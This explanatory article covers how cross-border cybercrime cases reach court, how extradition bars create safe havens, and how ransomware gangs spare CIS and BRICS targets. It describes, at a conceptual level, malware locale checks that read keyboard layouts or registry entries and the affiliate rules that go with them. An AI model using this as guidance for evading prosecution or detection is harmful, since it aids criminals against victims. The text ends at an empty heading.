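# Safe havens and non-extradition in cross-border cybercrime enforcement

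## How does a cross-border cybercrime case reach a court?

Cross-border cybercrime is crime that targets or uses computers and in which the offender and the victims are in different countries. The police in the victims' country usually have the most reason to pursue it, but they cannot make an arrest where the offender lives. They need the government there to act, and some governments neither extradite such suspects nor prosecute them. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. A safe haven is a state where a suspect faces little risk of either extradition or prosecution for crimes against victims abroad.

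Three technical terms come up throughout. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without their users' help. A botnet is a network of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. Ransomware is malicious software that attackers use to encrypt or steal data and demand payment, and the term also refers to the crime itself. When ransomware hit Colorado's transport department in February 2018, the attackers demanded three bitcoin, then about $27,000. *To Catch a Hacker*, a study by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the American think tank Third Way, reports that the department refused, lost the use of 150 servers and shut down 2,000 computers.

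In a hypothetical case, a man lives in state A, where he is a citizen. He rents servers in state B and uses them to break into hospitals in state C, where he copies patient records, encrypts the originals and demands money. A host state is a state where a suspect lives or where the computers in question run, so A and B are both host states. C wants to put him on trial.

### Jurisdiction and dual criminality

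Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a matter. All three states have some here, because the man acted in A and is its citizen, the servers were in B, and the harm occurred in C. States seldom lack legal grounds to prosecute a cybercrime, and when several have them, they normally consult to decide which goes first. C's difficulty is enforcement, because its judges can issue a warrant for the man's arrest but its police have no authority to carry it out in A.

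So C has to ask for help, and much of the help it can request depends on dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. If A's criminal code covered theft and extortion but not breaking into a computer, A could refuse a request based only on the break-in. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is the best-known attempt to close such gaps. Its preamble commits the signatories to a common criminal policy, through suitable legislation and closer cooperation. A teaching module by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) says that matching laws are essential, but that cooperation can be hard even where states have them.

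### Identifying the man and gathering evidence

C's investigators begin with evidence the victims hold, such as server logs, a ransom note or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. They can collect this without another country's permission. But the records that link a server to a person are in other countries. The hosting company in B has the customer's payment details and the IP addresses he logged in from, and an internet provider in A can match one of those addresses to a household. To make such records harder to obtain, some attackers spread their servers over countries that do not work together, a practice that a security specialist interviewed by TechTarget called "infrastructure laundering".

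Investigators can still identify suspects. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* describes Operation Trident Breach, an FBI case against a gang that had stolen at least $79 million, largely by emptying bank accounts with malware called Zeus. In 2009 the investigators found the gang's chat server and began to read its messages. Members discussed business deals as well as toys and expensive holidays, and the FBI and its foreign partners gradually identified them.

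A name alone is not proof, so C also needs the hosting company's records in a form that a court will accept. To get them, it traditionally uses mutual legal assistance, which is formal help between states in gathering evidence rather than surrendering people. The request goes from government to government, and UNODC notes that B can refuse it, for instance if complying would breach B's human rights obligations. Delay is a more common problem. *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*, a newsletter from the electronic-evidence company HaystackID, cites a European Commission comparison in which mutual legal assistance takes ten months on average, while a European Investigation Order, which EU states use among themselves, takes up to 120 days.

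Eurojust's *Electronic evidence*, a page from the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, notes that no common rule sets how long service providers must keep data, so in the ten months a request can take, log files may be deleted before it reaches anyone who could preserve them. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) similarly faults governments for not designing these channels for short-lived data.

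Since August 2026, authorities in most EU states have been able to get electronic evidence faster by sending an order directly to a service provider in another member state, without a request to that state's government, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU’s e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* explains. The Commission puts the time for such an order at ten days. This helps C a good deal if B and C are both in the EU, but it doesn't help C get the laptop in the man's flat in A.

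### Warrant, Red Notice and arrest

If C's prosecutors have enough evidence, they charge the man and a judge in C issues a warrant. Foreign governments have no say in this and don't have to act on it. C can then ask INTERPOL, the international police organisation, for a Red Notice, which asks police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. INTERPOL's *Red Notices* explains that a notice is based on the requesting country's own warrant or court order and is not itself an arrest warrant. A task force checks each request against INTERPOL's rules and may reject it, and INTERPOL cannot compel any country to make an arrest.

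The effect of a notice therefore depends on the country where the suspect is found. In some countries, a notice is enough for immediate provisional arrest, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Back to Basics Part 2*. American law prohibits an arrest on the notice alone. According to the US Department of Justice's *Provisional Arrests and International Extradition Requests*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, an arrest first requires a valid extradition treaty that covers the crime, a diplomatic request for provisional arrest, and then a complaint and a warrant from an American court.

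If the man stays in country A, only A's police can arrest him, and much can go wrong even when they have agreed to do so. Police from five countries had planned to arrest dozens of Trident Breach suspects on 29 September 2010. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, put off the raids there for weeks while FBI agents waited in Donetsk. It then reported that it had lost track of the main Ukrainian target, Vyacheslav Penchukov, whose flat was empty and unnaturally clean. The SBU detained five other people that night, but none of them stayed in custody for long.

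### Extradition and trial

An arrest in country A starts a second procedure, which addresses whether to surrender the suspect, not whether the suspect is guilty. PILON, a network of Pacific island law officers, describes extradition as an administrative process between governments. The requested state needs a legal basis for extradition, either in its own legislation or in a treaty. The United States has no extradition treaty with dozens of countries, including Russia and China.

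Russia's Code of Criminal Procedure, in the 2012 version that the University of Nottingham's *Extradition* reproduces in English, shows how many people can stop an extradition. The Prosecutor General or a deputy decides whether to extradite. The suspect has ten days to appeal, and three judges then have a month to check the decision against Russian law and Russia's treaties, without discussing the suspect's guilt. A further appeal can go to the Supreme Court. The act must be a crime in both countries and carry more than a year in prison. The requesting state must also guarantee that it will try the suspect only for the crime in its request, a rule known as speciality.

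Under the same code, Russia must refuse extradition if the suspect is a Russian citizen, if it has given him asylum from persecution, if a Russian court has already sentenced him for the same act, or if the time limit for prosecution has run out. It may also refuse if the act took place on Russian territory. This matters more for hacking than for most crimes, because a foreigner who attacks hospitals abroad from a flat in Moscow has arguably acted in Russia, so Russia could refuse to extradite him too.

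Once the man is in C, C alone conducts the trial. The court may still acquit him, and the evidence can be many years old by then. Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian, broke into American companies' networks between November 2019 and April 2020 to plant the Ryuk ransomware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Armenian National Extradited to the United States Pleads Guilty*. Ukraine extradited him in June 2025, and he pleaded guilty in July 2026, more than six years after the last of those attacks. Extradition between close partners can also be slow. The US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Ireland in Connection with Conti Ransomware* describes a man from Cork whom American prosecutors indicted in 2023 and who first appeared in an American court in late 2025.

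### Why a host state may not act

If C has sent A everything that A's law requires and nothing happens, A may be unable to act. UNODC reports that many countries lack enough trained investigators, money and equipment for cybercrime work. A police force that cannot examine a seized computer can do little about another country's request.

A's law may also forbid surrender, most often because its constitution bars the extradition of citizens. Ukraine's constitution has such a bar, so the SBU could frighten one Trident Breach suspect with the prospect of an American prison but could not lawfully send him there. Vardanyan had no such protection in Ukraine because he was Armenian. This kind of bar does not by itself create a safe haven, since A can still try its citizen at home.

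The remaining possibility is that A could lawfully act but chooses not to. Agents from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had met the Americans in Kyiv, offered to trade information and helped plan the 2010 operation. They stopped answering when the day of the operation came. "It was months of silence," Jim Craig, the FBI agent who led the case, told MIT Technology Review.

It is hard to tell from outside why a state has failed to extradite or prosecute a suspect, and one case can involve several reasons. While the SBU delayed, the Americans in Donetsk did not know whether the cause was ordinary disorganisation or something worse. A former SBU officer later said that Penchukov had used corrupt connections to have the proceedings against him moved to the Donetsk office and eventually dropped. If that is right, Ukraine's constitution prevented the suspects' extradition to the United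 States, and corrupt officials also protected Penchukov from trial in Ukraine. The reason matters because training and equipment help only a state that is willing to act but unable to. A government that has decided to do nothing can also cite its constitution, which is less damaging than admitting the decision.

### The chance of punishment as a product

The stages form a chain, so the chance that a given offence ends in punishment is a product:

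P(punishment) = P(identified) × P(custody if identified) × P(conviction if in custody)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that police identify the offender in 30% of cases, 5% of identified offenders end up in custody, and courts convict 90% of those in custody. Then 1.35% of cases end in conviction (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9). If better detective work doubled the identification rate to 60%, that share would rise to 2.7%. Raising the custody rate to 50% instead would bring it to 13.5%.

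Doubling any one factor doubles the hypothetical offender's risk, but custody has more room to rise than identification does. Even if identification were certain, the risk would be only 4.5%.

Real figures are scarce, and they measure different things. The *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, published by Germany's federal police (the Bundeskriminalamt), lists 207,888 cybercrimes recorded in 2025 in which the offender was abroad or in an unknown place. Police cleared 2.0% of these, compared with 31.4% of domestic cybercrimes. "Cleared" means that police know the identity of at least one suspect, so the rate measures how often suspects are identified, not how many are in custody. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of borders, because cases in which nobody has located the offender are counted as foreign, and they make up the great majority of that category.

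Eoyang and colleagues estimated a US arrest rate of about 0.3% by dividing roughly 900 arrests in 2016 by 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre. They combined arrest counts from several agencies, including one carried over from earlier years, and they warn that an arrest is not a conviction. After allowing for crimes that victims never report, they put the rate closer to 0.05%. Lawfare reported that Third Way found no dataset from which to calculate a worldwide figure.

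The result of the worked example depends heavily on its inputs. Replacing the identification rate of 0.3 with the German rate of 0.02 lowers the chance of punishment to 0.09%. Identification then has more room to improve than custody, which reverses the advice to work on custody first. Which advice is right depends on the offender. Someone who commits a single small fraud will probably never be identified. A man who attacks a hundred hospitals gives investigators a hundred chances to identify him, but A will refuse to arrest him however many attacks he commits. The relevant figure for him is therefore the 4.5% ceiling, which is the chance of punishment when identification is certain.

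The model also holds two factors fixed while the third changes, although the stages are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, because each is conditional on the stage before. The Bundeskriminalamt notes that legal hurdles and unwilling governments abroad can prevent identification as well as prosecution, even where investigators have promising leads. If A began to cooperate, both would probably become more likely, and the gain would exceed the one in the example. The conviction rate could fall, however, since prosecutors who now pursue only their strongest cases abroad would bring weaker ones too.

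Offenders also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the actual risk. In April 2010, another hacker warned Penchukov that the FBI was reading his crew's messages. He was afraid at first, above all of being sent to the United States. Then he and his crew changed their nicknames and kept using the same server for another month.

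## Which states refuse to extradite their citizens, and must they prosecute instead?

Article 25 of Ukraine's constitution protected Penchukov from extradition, and many other countries also bar the extradition of their citizens by constitution or statute. The usual justification is that the state will try its citizens itself. Its treaties and domestic law determine whether it must do so, and Russian law leaves much of that decision to prosecutors.

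### Russia's rules on surrender

Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation*, adopted in 1993, forbids Russia from deporting or extraditing its citizens. It makes no exception for serious crimes. Under Article 62, a second nationality does not reduce a citizen's rights, so a Russian who also holds an Israeli passport has the same protection.

Two statutes repeat the ban, according to the English versions that the University of Nottingham publishes. Article 13 of the Criminal Code prohibits extraditing citizens for crimes committed in foreign states, and Article 464 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lists citizenship as the first mandatory ground for refusal. Even if parliament repealed both provisions, Article 61 would still prevent the extradition of citizens.

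Foreigners have weaker protection than Russian citizens. Article 63 of the constitution allows Russia to extradite people accused of crimes under a federal law or a treaty. It excludes anyone whom another state is persecuting for political convictions and, as a constitutional rule of dual criminality, anyone wanted for conduct that is not a crime in Russia. Under Article 13 of the Criminal Code, Russia "may" extradite foreigners and stateless people. A Spanish hacker in Moscow therefore cannot rely on his nationality to avoid extradition. Whether Russia extradites him depends on the Prosecutor General and on the mandatory grounds for refusal listed in Article 464.

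Russia has recently lengthened that list. According to Gazeta.ru's *Путин запретил выдавать другим странам иностранцев, служащих в российской армии* (2026), a new law adds a ground to Article 464. Russia can no longer surrender foreign citizens or stateless people, for trial or to serve a sentence, if they serve or have served under contract in its forces and took part in combat. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the lower house of parliament passed it on 26 February 2026, according to TASS's *Duma adopts law on refusing extradition of foreigners* (2026). President Vladimir Putin signed it in March.

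Many of these men could already have come under Article 61 by becoming citizens. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Extradition of Foreign Nationals Who Fought in Its Army* reports that since January 2024 foreign recruits have been able to get Russian citizenship without a language exam or the usual five years' residence. The new law also protects those who have not yet applied or never will. Lawmakers wrote it for soldiers, and there is no sign they had hackers in mind, but it would also cover a foreigner wanted abroad for ransomware who had fought under contract.

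A further extension would matter more for cybercrime. Radio Svoboda's *МВД предложило не выдавать за рубеж получивших любые виды убежища* reports that Russia's Interior Ministry has drafted amendments under which any form of asylum, including temporary protection, would prevent extradition, not only asylum from persecution. The article names Enrique Arias Gil, a university teacher from Madrid who already has asylum in Russia, as one possible beneficiary. Spain accuses him of espionage and of cyberattacks on Russia's behalf, and investigators link him to the pro-Kremlin hacking group NoName057. Spain's National Court has issued a warrant for him, and he is on Europol's most wanted list.

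### Putin's offer of reciprocal surrender

Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its own nationals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Exchange Cyber Criminals With U.S., Putin Says* (2021). The article, citing Reuters, reports that Putin nevertheless told Russian state television in June 2021 that Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States did the same. He was due to meet President Joe Biden in Geneva days later. Biden planned to raise ransomware at the summit, after attacks on a large American fuel pipeline and the meat processor JBS that were believed to have come from Russia.

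If the attackers were Russian citizens, Putin had no lawful way to extradite them. A treaty with Washington would not have helped, because Russia's constitution ranks above its treaties. Article 61 of the constitution, which bans extraditing citizens, would have been very hard to amend. It is in the chapter on rights, and under Article 135 parliament cannot amend that chapter itself; a special Constitutional Assembly has to draft a new constitution. Article 55 lets federal laws restrict rights where state security requires it, and the government might have tried to use it to allow extradition. It would still have needed a new law, since the Criminal Code and the Code of Criminal Procedure also contained the ban.

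Putin's offer could have covered foreigners living in Russia. He may have meant only them, or some exchange outside the extradition system, but the words Reuters quoted contain neither limit. American law was also an obstacle, because the United States normally needs a treaty to extradite anyone and has none with Russia.

### Other countries' rules

Lord Kennet asked the British government in 1995 whether it had noticed Russia's new Article 61. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Chalker replied for the government that the article was "not an unusual position" and that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions.

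Article 16(2) of Germany's Basic Law forbids the extradition of Germans, but since 2000 it has allowed legislation to make exceptions for other EU states and for international courts, provided that the rule of law is observed. In July 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down Germany's first statute implementing the European Arrest Warrant, the EU's fast surrender procedure, because it did too little to protect citizens. Under the statute that replaced it, Germany can surrender a citizen for trial only if the offence has a significant link to the requesting state and that state offers to send him back to serve his sentence if he wishes. A German who attacks French hospitals might therefore stand trial in France, but Germany cannot extradite him to the United States for attacking American ones.

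Article 5(LI) of Brazil's constitution bars the extradition of anyone who is Brazilian by birth. Brazil can extradite a naturalised citizen only for an ordinary crime committed before naturalisation or for proven involvement in drug trafficking, so it could not extradite someone for ransomware attacks committed after becoming Brazilian. Article 8 of China's Extradition Law of 2000 requires China to reject a request for anyone who is a Chinese national under Chinese law. Because this ban is in a statute, China's legislature could change it without amending the constitution, which Russia's legislature cannot do. Article 25 of Ukraine's constitution, like Article 61 of Russia's, makes no exception for friendly states.

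The United States and the United Kingdom do extradite their citizens. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3196, the Secretary of State may surrender a US citizen even where the treaty does not oblige the United States to do so. Britain's Extradition Act 2003 has no nationality bar. British judges can refuse extradition on other grounds, such as a risk to the person's human rights, but these also protect foreigners in Britain.

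The case of Carlos Ghosn, the former head of Nissan, involved both approaches. He escaped from Japan in December 2019 while awaiting trial for financial crimes and went to Lebanon, where he is a citizen. Lebanon does not extradite its citizens. In 2021 the United States extradited two of its own citizens, Michael Taylor and his son Peter, to Japan for helping Ghosn escape, and a Tokyo court sent both to prison.

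### Reasons for the bar, and objections

One reason for the bar is that a state owes its citizens protection. Article 61 of Russia's constitution both bans their extradition and guarantees them protection abroad, and a government that handed them to foreign police would seem to break that guarantee. Another reason is distrust of foreign courts, where a defendant may not understand the language, may be far from his family and may face prejudice or a much longer sentence than at home. This second reason fits Germany's exception well, because the exception depends on whether the other state observes the rule of law. It fits Russia's ban less well, because the ban applies even to countries whose courts Russia does not distrust.

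Critics of the bar on extraditing citizens can reply that an unfair trial is as bad for a foreigner as for a citizen. Judges can address worries about foreign courts by examining the particular court and defendant, as British judges do. A rule based on nationality protects citizens who would get a fair trial abroad but not foreigners who wouldn't. The argument that a state should protect its citizens is harder to dismiss, because most people think a state owes more to its own citizens than to others. But this argument supports protecting citizens from mistreatment, and a fair trial is not mistreatment. The man in state A chose victims in state C, so he has little reason to complain that C's law applies to him.

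States that have no bar on extraditing their citizens also distrust foreign courts, and Russia's own requests often fail for that reason. According to figures from Russia's Prosecutor General, reported in Interfax's *Путин подписал законы об ограничениях для скрывающихся за границей от наказания* (2026), other countries refused 102 Russian extradition requests in 2024 and declined to surrender 109 people in the first eleven months of 2025. Russian officials call the refusals political, though the governments concerned might answer that some of the charges were political too.

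Neither argument for the bar on extraditing citizens justifies leaving a suspect untried. If A tries the suspect itself, it protects him from C's courts and the victims in C still get a verdict. Defenders of the bar therefore usually pair it with a second rule, extradite or prosecute, which requires a state that refuses to surrender a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors.

### Extradite or prosecute

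Smolkova (2026), in *Transfer of Criminal Proceedings*, traces the duty to extradite or prosecute to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote that a state must either surrender or punish those who have injured another state. Grotius thought the duty was general, but today it comes mostly from treaties that cover particular crimes or countries. The cybercrime conventions contain versions of it. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty exists without a treaty, and the case for it is weak for ordinary crimes such as computer fraud.

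Even where the duty applies, a state that refuses extradition only has to submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide on the evidence whether to bring charges. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), a case about torture, the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had to do this if it did not extradite Chad's former ruler Hissène Habré. A's prosecutors could therefore study C's file, conclude that the evidence was too weak and close the case without breaking the rule.

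Russian law gives prosecutors ample power to try a hacker at home. CJAD's *Jurisdiction*, a collection of national provisions, reproduces the relevant articles of the Criminal Code in English. Under Article 11, anyone who commits a crime on Russian territory is liable under Russian law. Article 12 extends liability to citizens who commit crimes abroad, unless a foreign court has already convicted them. An earlier version of Article 12 also required the act to be a crime where it was committed. Article 11 would probably cover a Russian who attacked foreign hospitals from Moscow, and Article 12 would if a court decided that the crime took place abroad.

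The Insider's *Extradite or prosecute* describes a bill from a group of Russian MPs led by Irina Yarovaya. Russia could already send case files abroad so that another state could try a foreigner for a crime committed in Russia. The bill would extend this power to cases against Russians living abroad whom other countries would not extradite, and its explanatory note cited the principle of extradite or prosecute. The bill appears to have become Federal Law 392-FZ, since the explanatory notes match. According to Smolkova, critics were already discussing the draft in September 2024, and the law is dated 27 October 2025 and took effect on 7 November.

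The original bill amended one article of the Code of Criminal Procedure, and the final law amended two. Under the new Article 458, if a suspect's absence from Russia makes it impossible to carry out procedural steps with him, the case file goes to the Prosecutor General's office, which can ask the foreign state to prosecute. The suspect's nationality no longer matters. Under the new Article 459, when another state asks Russia to prosecute someone in Russia for a crime committed on that state's territory, the Prosecutor General's office considers the request under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. If the suspect came to Russia before a case against him began abroad, Russian investigators "may" open one using the foreign state's materials.

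So C can now send Russia a file under a clearer procedure, but Article 459 does not itself oblige Russia to bring charges, though an applicable treaty might. The European Convention on the Transfer of Proceedings in Criminal Matters (1972) sets out a procedure for such transfers. Smolkova considers it still in force for Russia, within limits, because it was not among the treaties that Russia ended in 2023 after leaving the Council of Europe. The Convention would be of limited use to C, because a state may refuse a transfer if it thinks the offence is political or if the crime took place outside its territory.

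Critics of the 2025 law objected that it conflicts with Article 61. Russia would not physically surrender a citizen, but it would ask a foreign court to try him, and Smolkova agrees that this looks like indirect extradition. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the Russian human rights project Dept.One, also objected in The Insider that the constitution promises Russians protection abroad. He expected the Russian authorities to use the procedure against political emigrants, for example over online comments. His warning also applies to the general rule of prosecuting instead of extraditing, since a state that prosecuted every case sent by other governments would sometimes be prosecuting their critics.

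### Trying the case where the evidence is not

If A is willing to try its citizen, its prosecutors face the problem that C's prosecutors had before, because most of the evidence and witnesses are abroad.

Smirnov explains that when a state prosecutes instead of extraditing, its prosecutors must first obtain the documents and decide whether they contain enough to open a case. They must then question witnesses. They can invite witnesses to come, promise that those who do will not face prosecution for earlier acts, or ask the witnesses' own country to question them through mutual legal assistance. Complex cases also require forensic examinations, and the defence may have a right to question the experts. Smirnov was discussing Russian cases tried in Europe, and he thought that those with many witnesses would rarely reach a court. The same steps would apply to an American ransomware case in Moscow.

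Hacking evidence also makes a trial in A more difficult. To prove who was at the keyboard, C may have to reveal how its agents read the gang's messages or who their informant was. C might reveal this to a court in a friendly country, but doing so in a state whose security service may have links to the suspect could ruin other investigations. The witnesses, mostly hospital technicians, might have to travel to A and testify through interpreters. A also faces little local pressure to hold a trial, since the victims do not vote or pay taxes there.

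C also takes a risk by handing the case over. Smolkova summarises a model treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1990. Under it, the state that asks for the transfer suspends its own prosecution when the other state accepts, and must drop the case permanently once there is a final decision. A weak prosecution in A could then end in an acquittal or a token sentence that C has to accept. Some governments, including the United States according to Smolkova, reject all transfers because they regard them as a loss of sovereignty.

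Even between close allies, a suspect's home country may decide not to prosecute because the evidence and witnesses are abroad. American prosecutors accused Gary McKinnon, a British man, of breaking into 97 US military and NASA computers in 2001 and 2002. Britain could have extradited him and for years intended to, but in October 2012 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, refused on the grounds that he was so likely to kill himself that extradition would breach his human rights. Two months later the Crown Prosecution Service announced that it would not prosecute him in Britain either. Most of the evidence and witnesses were in the United States, and the service cited the difficulty of bringing sensitive American material and government witnesses to London, as well as the time that had passed. C therefore has reason to expect little from a less friendly state, even one that acts in good faith.

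### Does the bar create a safe haven?

A suspect's citizenship may or may not block his extradition, and his own country may or may not prosecute him; all four combinations have occurred. The table classifies cases by whether the suspect's nationality prevented his extradition to a country he was accused of attacking. McKinnon's case therefore counts as one without a citizenship bar, although Britain refused to extradite him on another ground.

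| | Prosecuted at home | Not prosecuted at home |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship bar | François Cousteix, France: took over Twitter accounts in 2009; a French court gave him a suspended sentence in 2010 | Vyacheslav Penchukov, Ukraine: proceedings moved to Donetsk and eventually dropped, according to a former SBU officer |
| No citizenship bar | Daniel Kaye, United Kingdom: attacked a Liberian phone company; a British court jailed him in 2019 | Gary McKinnon, United Kingdom: extradition refused in 2012; no British prosecution |

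Cousteix, who called himself Hacker Croll, got into Twitter's administrative tools from France and reached accounts that included Barack Obama's. French law did not allow his extradition to the United States, but French police investigated him with the FBI and a court in Clermont-Ferrand convicted him. The bar did not give him a safe haven, though his suspended five-month sentence was probably lighter than an American one would have been. A state without such a bar has much more freedom. Britain first surrendered Kaye to Germany, which convicted him of an attack on Deutsche Telekom's customers, and later tried him itself for the attacks in Liberia.

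The suspects in both right-hand cells avoided trial at home, although only one was in a state that bars the extradition of its citizens. Together, the four cases show that such a bar does not always create a safe haven and that a suspect can avoid trial without one. Four cases are too few to show how often each combination occurs, and the outcome in McKinnon's case depended on his health. Kaye's conviction suggests that other hackers in Britain could not expect the same result.

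The bar can still make a large difference to the risk. Since a suspect is normally either surrendered or tried at home for the same offence, his chance of facing trial is roughly the sum of the two probabilities:

P(trial) = P(extradited) + P(tried at home)

A bar on extraditing citizens removes a suspect's risk of extradition but leaves the risk of trial at home. If, for illustration, those risks were 40% and 30%, the bar would lower the total from 70% to 30%. If prosecutors at home never acted, it would lower the total from 40% to zero. The bar therefore weakens enforcement proportionally much more in a state with passive or corrupt prosecutors than in one like France. It may also make trial at home more likely, because a state that cannot extradite its citizens has more reason to develop the laws and habits needed to try them.

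A better test of how much citizenship matters is to compare citizens and foreigners in the same country. Ukraine extradited Vardanyan, an Armenian, in 2025 but could not have extradited Penchukov, a Ukrainian. Citizenship seems to have mattered a great deal there, although the two cases are fifteen years apart and Ukraine's relations with Washington changed in between. Spain cannot get Arias Gil extradited from Russia, even though he has no Russian citizenship to protect him. His case is not typical, because Spain accuses him of attacks that served Russia's interests, and Russia might be less willing to shelter an ordinary foreign thief. Still, it suggests that repealing Article 61 alone would remove a Russian hacker's constitutional protection but leave the Prosecutor General to decide whether to extradite him.

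## How do criminals avoid domestic targets, and does it protect them?

Many Russian-speaking criminals refuse to attack Russia or its neighbours because a Russian prosecutor who can ignore a foreign request will find it harder to ignore a Russian company that has lost its files. They usually define the protected area as the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. In *Lawless Cyberspace*, a study of Eastern European cybercrime, Rodeheffer (2025) calls this restriction the "golden rule" of much of the region's underground. Criminals apply it through code in the malware and written rules for the people who use it.

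### The locale check

A locale check is code in malware that inspects a computer's language, keyboard or location to determine whether the machine appears to be in a country the criminals avoid. On Windows, it can read the installed keyboard layouts or entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. If it finds a match with a list in its code, the malware exits without installing itself.

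KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes such a list in DarkSide, the ransomware that the FBI blamed for the May 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline. The list covered the main CIS members and Syria, which the related GandCrab and REvil programmes also avoided infecting. The technique is older than these gangs, since an early version of the Conficker worm, from 2008, checked for a Ukrainian keyboard.

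The check can spare foreign targets and hit domestic ones, because a language setting is only indirect evidence of where a computer is or who owns it. The malware would spare a Chicago hospital's computer if a Russian-speaking nurse had added a Cyrillic keyboard to it, even though the hospital is a permitted target. It would encrypt a Moscow bank's server if the server ran English-language Windows with only an English keyboard. Looking up the machine's internet address corrects some of these errors but creates others, since many companies send their traffic through servers abroad.

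Malware that stops when it finds any trace of Russian on a computer will hit fewer Russian companies, but it will also miss more foreign ones. Its author can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and an author who fears the local police will accept missing more foreign companies.

### Rules for forums and affiliates

Many ransomware attacks are carried out by affiliates, criminals who rent the ransomware from its developers and share the proceeds with them. An affiliate who breaks into a company by hand usually knows which company it is, so the developers can forbid attacks on certain countries. DarkSide and similar Russian-language affiliate programmes had long done so, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Rodeheffer found the same ban in the rules of Russian-language criminal forums and in advertisements for malware.

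Ransomware developers have some power to enforce a ban on domestic targets. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the administrator of The Gentlemen, the second most active ransomware group of 2026 by number of victims, builds the malware, runs the affiliates' control panel and manages the payments. Someone in that position can expel an affiliate who breaks the rules.

Programmes sometimes restrict attacks on other groups too. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, a REvil representative announced that affiliates could no longer attack healthcare, education or government bodies in any country, and would need approval before infecting anyone. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported the announcement as some Russian forums were distancing themselves from ransomware. Unlike the ban on CIS targets, these restrictions were meant to reduce attention from foreign governments.

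Written rules do not prevent every mistake by affiliates. In June 2026 a programme called Nova apologised to Eriell, an oilfield services company with its headquarters in Uzbekistan and an office in Moscow, after an affiliate attacked it. Lyons (2026), in *'Dumbass' criminal breaks the 'first rule of ransomware club'*, reports that Eriell itself had contacted the gang. Extortionists rarely apologise to victims, so Nova evidently thought that attacking this one was dangerous.

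The group of countries that ransomware operators avoid may also be growing. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a 2025 report by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, counted at least 21 ransomware programmes that had openly advertised for affiliates since May 2024. It observed that operators in this period blocked attacks on the BRICS countries as well as the CIS. The report's list of BRICS countries includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

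Recorded Future does not say how many programmes have this rule, and its own figures raise doubts about how well affiliates obey it. India was the seventh most targeted country in 2024, with 100 victims named on extortion websites. This count does not show that the rule failed, because some of the attacks came before May 2024 and others may have come from gangs that never adopted it. Still, the count indicates that BRICS membership gave Indian companies little protection that year.

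### Why criminals spare their neighbours

The simplest explanation is police procedure. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2021 that Russian authorities generally do not open a cybercrime investigation against a Russian unless a person or company in the country files an official complaint. If a hospital in Ohio complains to the FBI, no one in Russia has to respond. A gang with no Russian victims also causes little political trouble, because it has not disrupted local businesses or stolen residents' savings. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM similarly says that Russia lets professional gangs operate as long as they cause no domestic incidents.

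Avoiding Russian targets costs a gang little income compared with the risk of attacking them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russian victims would add $300,000 to a gang's yearly income but raise its leader's chance of prison by ten percentage points. Attacking them would be worthwhile only if he valued his freedom at less than $3 million ($300,000 ÷ 0.10). Excluding the BRICS countries costs more because China, India and Brazil have far more companies able to pay a ransom than the small CIS states.

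Patriotism is a rival explanation, and some evidence supports it. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) compared the targets of Russia-based groups with those of groups elsewhere, using data on more than 4,000 victims in 102 countries. According to SC Media, the study looked at national elections in the six most attacked countries, all in North America and Western Europe. Russia-based groups and the others behaved much alike five or six months before a vote, but attacks by Russia-based groups increased from about four months before.

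Six countries hold few national elections in any short period, so a few busy months could produce much of that pattern. The pattern also concerns which foreign victims gangs choose, and a gang could time its attacks to please the Kremlin while sparing Russian companies purely out of fear. Patriotism is also a better explanation for sparing Russia than for sparing Uzbekistan or Moldova, and the gangs included Ukrainians who had no reason to feel loyal to Moscow.

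Fear of local police explains the wider list better. Gang members in several former Soviet republics have reason to avoid trouble with the police at home. Allison Nixon of the investigations firm Unit221B told KrebsOnSecurity that Russian hackers use locale checks "for their legal protection". Fear of arrest explains the BRICS exclusions less well, since Brazilian police cannot arrest anyone in Moscow. Recorded Future suggests that operators want to avoid harming states that Russia considers friendly, because doing so could lose them their protection at home.

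A third possibility is that criminals avoid Russian victims because the money is hard to collect. Stealing from a Russian bank account leaves a trail that Russian police can inspect, whereas a foreign victim's cryptocurrency does not pass through a Russian bank until someone exchanges it. But cashing out in Russia was evidently possible, since Rodeheffer describes services that deliver cash by courier in major Russian cities, and one gang stole 3 billion roubles from Russian victims before its arrest. The difficulty may deter small thieves, but the greater danger for larger gangs is that the police will follow the money, so their motive is again fear of arrest.

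### What the victim data show

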